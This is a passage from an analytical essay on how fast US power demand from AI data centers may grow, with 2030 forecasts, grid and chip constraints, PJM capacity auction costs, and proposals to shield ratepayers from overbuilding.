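AI's use of power has probably kept up with the fastest scenario. Epoch AI estimated that running all the AI chips sold worldwide since 2022 would take about 30 GW at the end of 2025. It multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.5 to allow for cooling and other equipment. If half the chips were in the United States, they would take 15 GW, compared with 6.6 GW if demand had grown at a constant percentage rate from 4 GW toward 84 GW. The comparison favors the scenario, because Epoch AI counts chips that owners had not yet installed, assumes that every chip runs at full power and includes all kinds of AI.

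Forecasts for 2030 have also risen. BloombergNEF raised its forecast by 52 percent in seven months (*Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook*, 2026). Energy Connects' *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion* reports a similar total from Wood Mackenzie. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley updated the laboratory's estimates with newer data on equipment shipments.

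| Forecast | What it counts in the United States | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, fastest scenario | Generative AI | 84 GW |
| Ostrovsky | AI data centers, if recent trends continue | 100 GW |
| Energy Connects, from Wood Mackenzie | Capacity of all data centers | 110 GW |
| BloombergNEF | Capacity of all data centers | 118 GW |
| Smith and colleagues | Grid connections of all data centers | 148 GW |
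| Smith and colleagues | Average draw of all data centers | 74 GW |

The last two rows describe the same forecast of 649 TWh a year. Smith and colleagues assume that data centers draw on average half the power their grid connections allow, partly because operators build in so much backup.

So 84 GW is plausible as the capacity that AI sites might have, but too high as their average draw. All US data centers together average 74 GW in the laboratory's main forecast. *AI Power Surge* treats its figure as power that AI would actually draw, since it compares the figure with Texas's record peak of 85 GW. The *Full Stack* commentary says that 80 GW of new demand would use "well over 400 TWh" a year, half the energy total in the *Bottleneck* paper.

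84 GW is somewhat high even as a measure of capacity. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that AI accounts for nearly half of the capacity BloombergNEF projects. If that share holds in 2030, AI would account for a little under 60 GW.

Power shortages have delayed individual projects. The Information reports that the grid can supply only eight of a possible 20 buildings at Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, until new transmission lines are ready, which will take years. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data center capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation because of shortages of electrical equipment. Transformers that once took 24 to 30 months to arrive now take four or five years.

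Large sites are nevertheless opening. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that by November the computing equipment at Abilene could draw 824 MW, and that a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had passed 1 GW.

### Generating power on site

A developer that cannot wait for grid power can build its own power plant. Ostrovsky, who thinks US power supply will probably keep up with AI, reports that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. Wood Mackenzie expects annual spending on generating equipment for data centers to rise from $2.6 billion in 2025 to as much as $65 billion by 2030.

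Developers can afford this because electricity is cheap compared with chips. A 1 GW site running at 70 percent utilization would spend about $1.2 billion a year on electricity at $200 per megawatt-hour, an assumed price well above normal wholesale rates. Writing off $55 billion of construction and equipment over five years would cost $11 billion a year, so an owner would lose far more by leaving the chips idle than by overpaying for power.

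McGeady and colleagues favored such off-grid plants because they don't put ratepayers' money or the grid's reliability at risk. On-site generation fits their claim that developers will pay for speed, but it weakens the idea that the grid is a hard limit. It also complicates load forecasts, because a site that never connects to the grid increases AI's power use but not demand on the utility.

On-site plants don't remove every limit. They compete with utilities for the same scarce turbines, and they can harm people nearby. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in Memphis neighborhoods near xAI's site after the turbines arrived.

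### Would chips run out first?

McGeady and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the largest technology companies could not get enough electricity to run the chips they already owned. By 2026 there was more evidence of a chip shortage. Smith and colleagues, drawing on advice from market analysts, say the supply of the silicon pieces inside AI processors currently limits that market. They also found that recent forecasts had cut the number of AI processors expected to ship in 2030 by up to half, though the newer processors are larger and more powerful.

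CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, took about three months to put new equipment into service in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year, according to Epoch AI. That doesn't suggest chips are sitting in warehouses for lack of power, although a careful company would schedule deliveries to match its power connections. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30 percent in 2026, but a shortage of either chips or power could have caused that.

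Chip supply probably limits data centers in some places and grid connections in others. A developer in Northern Virginia may have chips on order but no grid connection, while one with its own gas plant may be waiting for chips from Nvidia. If chip supply is the tighter limit nationally, faster grid connections would mostly change where companies put their computing, and would add much less to the total than the CSIS papers imply.

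## Does McGeady think the United States could build too much power supply?

McGeady thought overbuilding was unlikely and that any surplus would eventually be useful. *Strategic Perspectives*, the 2024 CSIS commentary, argued that utilities expected so much growth that they would struggle to build too much, and that "the overbuild of one decade is a resource gift for the next." McGeady saw building too little as the bigger danger, because a factory or data center that faces a long, expensive wait for power may never open, and the region then loses the jobs and taxes.

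McGeady's best example is the high-voltage grid. Utilities built much of it between the 1940s and the 1960s with spare capacity, and cities and industries later grew up around it. McGeady added that the country would have to rebuild this grid anyway, because 70 percent of transmission lines are more than 25 years old. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because McGeady also wrote that lines last 50 to 80 years.

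### When does growth lower bills?

McGeady also argued that growth makes new investment cheaper for each customer, because utilities can spread the cost over more sales. For example, a hypothetical utility with fixed costs of $500 million a year and annual sales of 10 TWh must charge 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs, so a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $500. The utility then spends an extra $100 million a year on equipment for a data center that is expected to buy 3 TWh a year.

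| Outcome | Fixed costs (a year) | Sales | Household's share (a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new equipment | $500 million | 10 TWh | $500 |
| Data center buys 3 TWh | $600 million | 13 TWh | $462 |
| Data center buys 1 TWh | $600 million | 11 TWh | $545 |
| Data center never opens | $600 million | 10 TWh | $600 |
| Data center buys 3 TWh, but the equipment costs twice as much | $700 million | 13 TWh | $538 |

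McGeady's argument works if the data center arrives and the new equipment costs less per unit sold than the old. If it costs more, bills rise even when the forecast is exactly right. This may happen in Virginia. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Lovins, 2025) cites a state study in which household bills rise by $14 to $37 a month by 2040, before inflation, while growth driven mainly by data centers could nearly triple the state's electricity use.

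### Why malinvestment worried McGeady more

Ratepayers pay for all grid investment, so McGeady wanted to know how much new capacity each dollar bought. Utilities were spending roughly $25 billion a year on transmission and distribution. McGeady said 90 percent of it went to "local" and "reliability" projects that had no regulatory oversight and added little or no capacity. He called this malinvestment and thought it made big high-voltage lines look unaffordable.

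This is partly because a line crossing several states benefits all of them, so no single state wants its customers to pay for it. McGeady wanted Congress to help fund such lines. McGeady also wanted utilities to stop replacing old lines with new ones of the same voltage, and to install equipment that lets existing lines carry more power.

The 90 percent figure doesn't show that utilities wasted the money, because replacing a worn-out line prevents outages even if the new line carries no more power than the old one. McGeady's remedy also depends on the growth forecasts, because a larger line is better value only if someone eventually uses the extra capacity.

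### What happens to equipment nobody needs yet?

The "resource gift" argument is strongest for shared transmission lines, as McGeady acknowledged. If one data center cancels, other customers and power plants can use the line for decades. A gas plant can also serve other customers or replace an old coal plant, but only where the local grid can deliver its power, and it needs staff and maintenance while it sits idle. A substation built for a single data center may be nearly worthless unless another large customer takes over the site.

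Network upgrades are the most reusable equipment but also the hardest to charge to one company. McGeady and colleagues noted in 2025 that a utility can easily assign the cost of a power plant to a single data center, while the costs and benefits of network upgrades spread across many customers. Consumer advocates from five states complained that federal regulators had not settled who pays for such upgrades in PJM's territory (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

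Existing customers usually pay for the excess supply until demand catches up. In the invented example, a ten-year wait would cost the household $1,000, and a family that moved away before then would never benefit. Sometimes no one benefits, as with the Washington Public Power System's unfinished nuclear plants.

### Could there be a national surplus?

Lovins, a longtime advocate of energy efficiency, warned in May 2025 of a "12-figure overbuild," meaning at least $100 billion. He pointed to a 1999 coal-industry prediction that computers and the internet would use half of US electricity by 2020. Companies then built hundreds of power plants that nobody needed, and their investors lost money.

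McGeady and colleagues drew a different lesson from the same period, citing the 220 GW of gas plants built between 2001 and 2005 as evidence that the country can build quickly. Both readings are fair, because investors lost money on plants that later gave the grid years of spare capacity. But when a regulated utility builds a plant that proves unnecessary, its customers may have to cover the loss.

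The consultancy McKinsey agrees with McGeady. In *Powering AI*, it says overbuilding is unlikely because power plants can serve many kinds of customer, unlike the surplus fiber-optic cables of the early 2000s. McKinsey counts about 40 GW of spare generation and 100 GW of committed new plants, but expects 50 to 75 GW of old plants to retire by 2030. That leaves 65 to 90 GW to meet about 120 GW of new demand, a shortage of 30 to 55 GW.

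The shortage would disappear if demand grew 25 to 46 percent less than McKinsey expects, which could easily happen. The lower estimates Wilson and colleagues collected, 60 to 65 GW of data center growth by 2030, would leave no national shortage. Even so, a generation surplus probably wouldn't last long, because owners could close old coal plants sooner. Local surpluses are more likely, since a spare plant in one region may not help another.

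### The 2025 proposals to protect ratepayers

In 2024 McGeady had called it "flawed and counterproductive" to treat growth as a burden on existing customers. By March 2025, McGeady and colleagues were listing the protection of ratepayers among the main tasks of federal policy. They made three proposals that would move risk elsewhere:

- The federal government would help pay for high-voltage lines and substations that serve data centers. The team thought the $2.4 billion left in an existing grid fund was far too little.
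- Data centers could build their own power supply off the grid, at "no financial risk to ratepayers."
- The Department of Energy would sign contracts to buy power from new nuclear plants and later resell it. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost $32 billion, including $18 billion of overruns, so few states want their ratepayers to take that risk alone.

Federal funding only moves the cost from ratepayers to taxpayers, who are largely the same people. An isolated power supply puts the risk on the data center's owner. But a data center off the grid pays nothing toward the grid's fixed costs, so the household in the example would keep paying $500 instead of $462, and ratepayers would not get the savings that McGeady promised in 2024.

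### PJM's prices did not fall

Ratepayers can lose money even when supply is short, as in the territory of the grid operator PJM. Power plants there earn money by selling electricity day to day and by promising to be available when demand peaks. PJM buys these promises in an annual auction that it is supposed to hold three years ahead. The price is per megawatt-day, or one megawatt kept available for one day.

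In the July 2024 auction, prices rose nearly tenfold in most of the region and the total cost reached $14 billion. In CSIS's *Soaring Capacity Prices and Changing Economics of Electric Reliability*, McGeady wrote that growing demand and coal plant closures contributed to the increase, but that the most important cause was PJM's decision to lower its ratings for gas plants after many failed in a 2022 winter storm. McGeady expected the high prices to attract new plants and keep some old ones open, and wrote that "prices should clear lower in the coming years."

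They have not fallen since. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, an analysis from SemiAnalysis, give these figures:

| | Before July 2024 | Four auctions, July 2024 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per megawatt-day | $29 | $270 to $333 |
| Cost of an auction | $2.2 billion | Up to $16.4 billion |
| Total cost | | $63.6 billion |
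| New capacity | | 4.8 GW |

In *The Capacity Auction Is Coming. Here's What We're Doing Now*, PJM's Keech says that PJM and the states' governors agreed to cap capacity prices at about $325 and set a floor of $175. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* that the July 2026 auction hit the cap. Prices would probably have gone higher without it.

In its December 2025 auction, PJM still bought 6.6 GW less than it needed for reliability, the first such shortfall in its history according to PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026). In July 2026 the gap was 6.8 GW.

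McGeady's prediction failed because developers could not respond to the high prices in time. Delays had left only 10 months between the July 2024 auction and the start of the delivery year, and even the latest auction left 23 months. Most new plants also could not apply to PJM for a grid connection between October 2021 and April 2026. McGeady knew about the connection backlog in 2024 but still expected prices to fall. The outcome still supports McGeady's broader worry about underbuilding, because PJM ran short of supply even while paying record prices.

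### Paying for demand that may never arrive

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates that data centers are responsible for $6.3 billion (38 percent) of the cost of the latest auction and $29.4 billion (46 percent) of the cost over four auctions, according to Conduit Street's *Data Center Demand Drives Higher PJM Capacity Costs*.

Boswall and colleagues put more blame on PJM. They calculate that it undercounts the capacity of existing plants by about 4 GW because it ignores how much better gas turbines run in cold air and how many owners have winterized their plants since 2022. They estimate that this cost customers $12 billion over two auctions. The two estimates can't be added together because they overlap, since high demand and undercounted supply both contribute to the same shortage.

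PJM uses its demand forecast to decide how much capacity to buy. If the forecast includes a data center that never opens, it can raise the price for everyone. PJM pays old plants the same price as new ones, so a higher price applies to the whole fleet. The July 2026 auction secured 138,318 MW, and at that volume each extra dollar per megawatt-day costs customers about $50 million a year.

Small errors can therefore be very expensive. Boswall and colleagues calculate that a better model would have saved customers $6.7 billion in the July 2024 auction while reducing the capacity purchased by only 14 MW.

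McGeady's "resource gift" argument doesn't apply to this kind of loss. Customers pay more, but most of the money goes to existing plants and leaves no extra supply for the next decade. The payments could be worthwhile if they kept plants from closing, but Boswall and colleagues report that existing plants typically offer their capacity for only $8 to $14 per megawatt-day.

The next auction is due on December 9, 2026. Consumer advocates from five states have asked for a delay because they fear customers will pay billions for speculative demand (Focal News, *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction*, 2026). The market monitor also wants PJM to take data centers out of the forecast before the auction (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*, 2026). PJM wants to go ahead and points out that the price cap limits the cost.

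### The emergency auction that did not happen

PJM planned to fill its 6.8 GW gap with a special auction in the autumn of 2026 that would offer new power sources contracts of up to 15 years. Boswall and colleagues warned that these contracts would run until 2043 and that customers would have to pay even if the expected data centers never came. No data center had committed to paying, and no state had yet passed rules to charge data centers.

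PJM did not hold the auction. On September 29, the day before bidding was due to open, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power markets, accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months. Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, reports that FERC's concerns were mainly about who would pay.

PJM (2026) filed a revised plan a month later. Bidding would now run from March 1 to March 28, 2027, with results on May 10. PJM would pay an average of up to $555 per megawatt-day, so buying the full 6.8 GW for 15 years could cost about $21 billion.

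But PJM may need far less. *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that after utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that the target could fall to as little as 630 MW. Buying that much would cost about $2 billion at the same price. If the auction had gone ahead on schedule, PJM might have signed 15-year contracts for more than ten times the new capacity it needed for 2028.

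Later growth might have used up the extra supply. Allsup (2026), in *PJM's Big Experiment is About to Begin*, reports that PJM expected to be 24 GW short by 2030, though that projection came before the utilities cut their forecasts. Still, the episode shows that overbuilding is a more immediate risk than McGeady suggested, because a forecast can change substantially in the few months before a grid operator signs a 15-year contract.

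The revised plan also changes who pays. Where a state gave no instructions, the original plan would have divided costs by each utility's existing peak demand as well as its forecast growth (PJM, 2026), so areas with few new data centers could have had to pay part of them. PJM now proposes to divide costs by the growth of large customers in each area. State regulators would probably still have to make sure that the data centers, not their neighbors, pay each area's share.

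### Making large customers carry the risk

Utilities and states can reduce these risks by requiring developers to commit money before anyone builds for them. In 2025, Ohio regulators approved such rules for the utility AEP Ohio. Data center developers must now show they can afford their projects, pay nonrefundable study fees, and pay an exit fee if they break their contracts.

Developers had requested 30 GW before the rules. RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?* reports that they then signed contracts for only 5.6 GW, on top of 12.2 GW already under contract. AEP Ohio's forecast of demand in 2030 fell by about a third, to 7.6 GW. Indiana Michigan Power adopted similar rules, and its forecast fell by about half, to 3.2 GW.

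This is good evidence that fees discourage speculative requests, though other changes in the market could explain part of the decline. The remaining demand is still large. AEP Ohio's contracts total 17.8 GW, compared with a typical peak of 10.5 GW for all its customers. The figures don't show whether ratepayers will be protected if a data center opens and then fails.

Minimum payments address the separate problem that data centers often use less power than they requested. RMI reports that data centers in Texas reached only about half of their requested demand and that large projects started about 220 days late on average. In the invented example, the data center could promise to pay at least $100 million a year whether or not it used the power. The household would then pay at most $500 if the equipment stayed within budget, and could still save money if the data center bought all 3 TWh.

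Regional rules are harder to agree on. PJM wanted to cut power to large customers during shortages if they had not brought enough new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October 2026 because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM and other grid operators filed new proposals, some of which cover customers that supply their own capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

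A promise to pay is worth little if the company goes bankrupt. Lovins therefore proposed that developers back their promises with bonds or insurance, so that an outside firm would judge the risk of default and charge for it. If insurers thought a project was likely to fail, they would charge the developer a high premium before the utility spent its customers' money.
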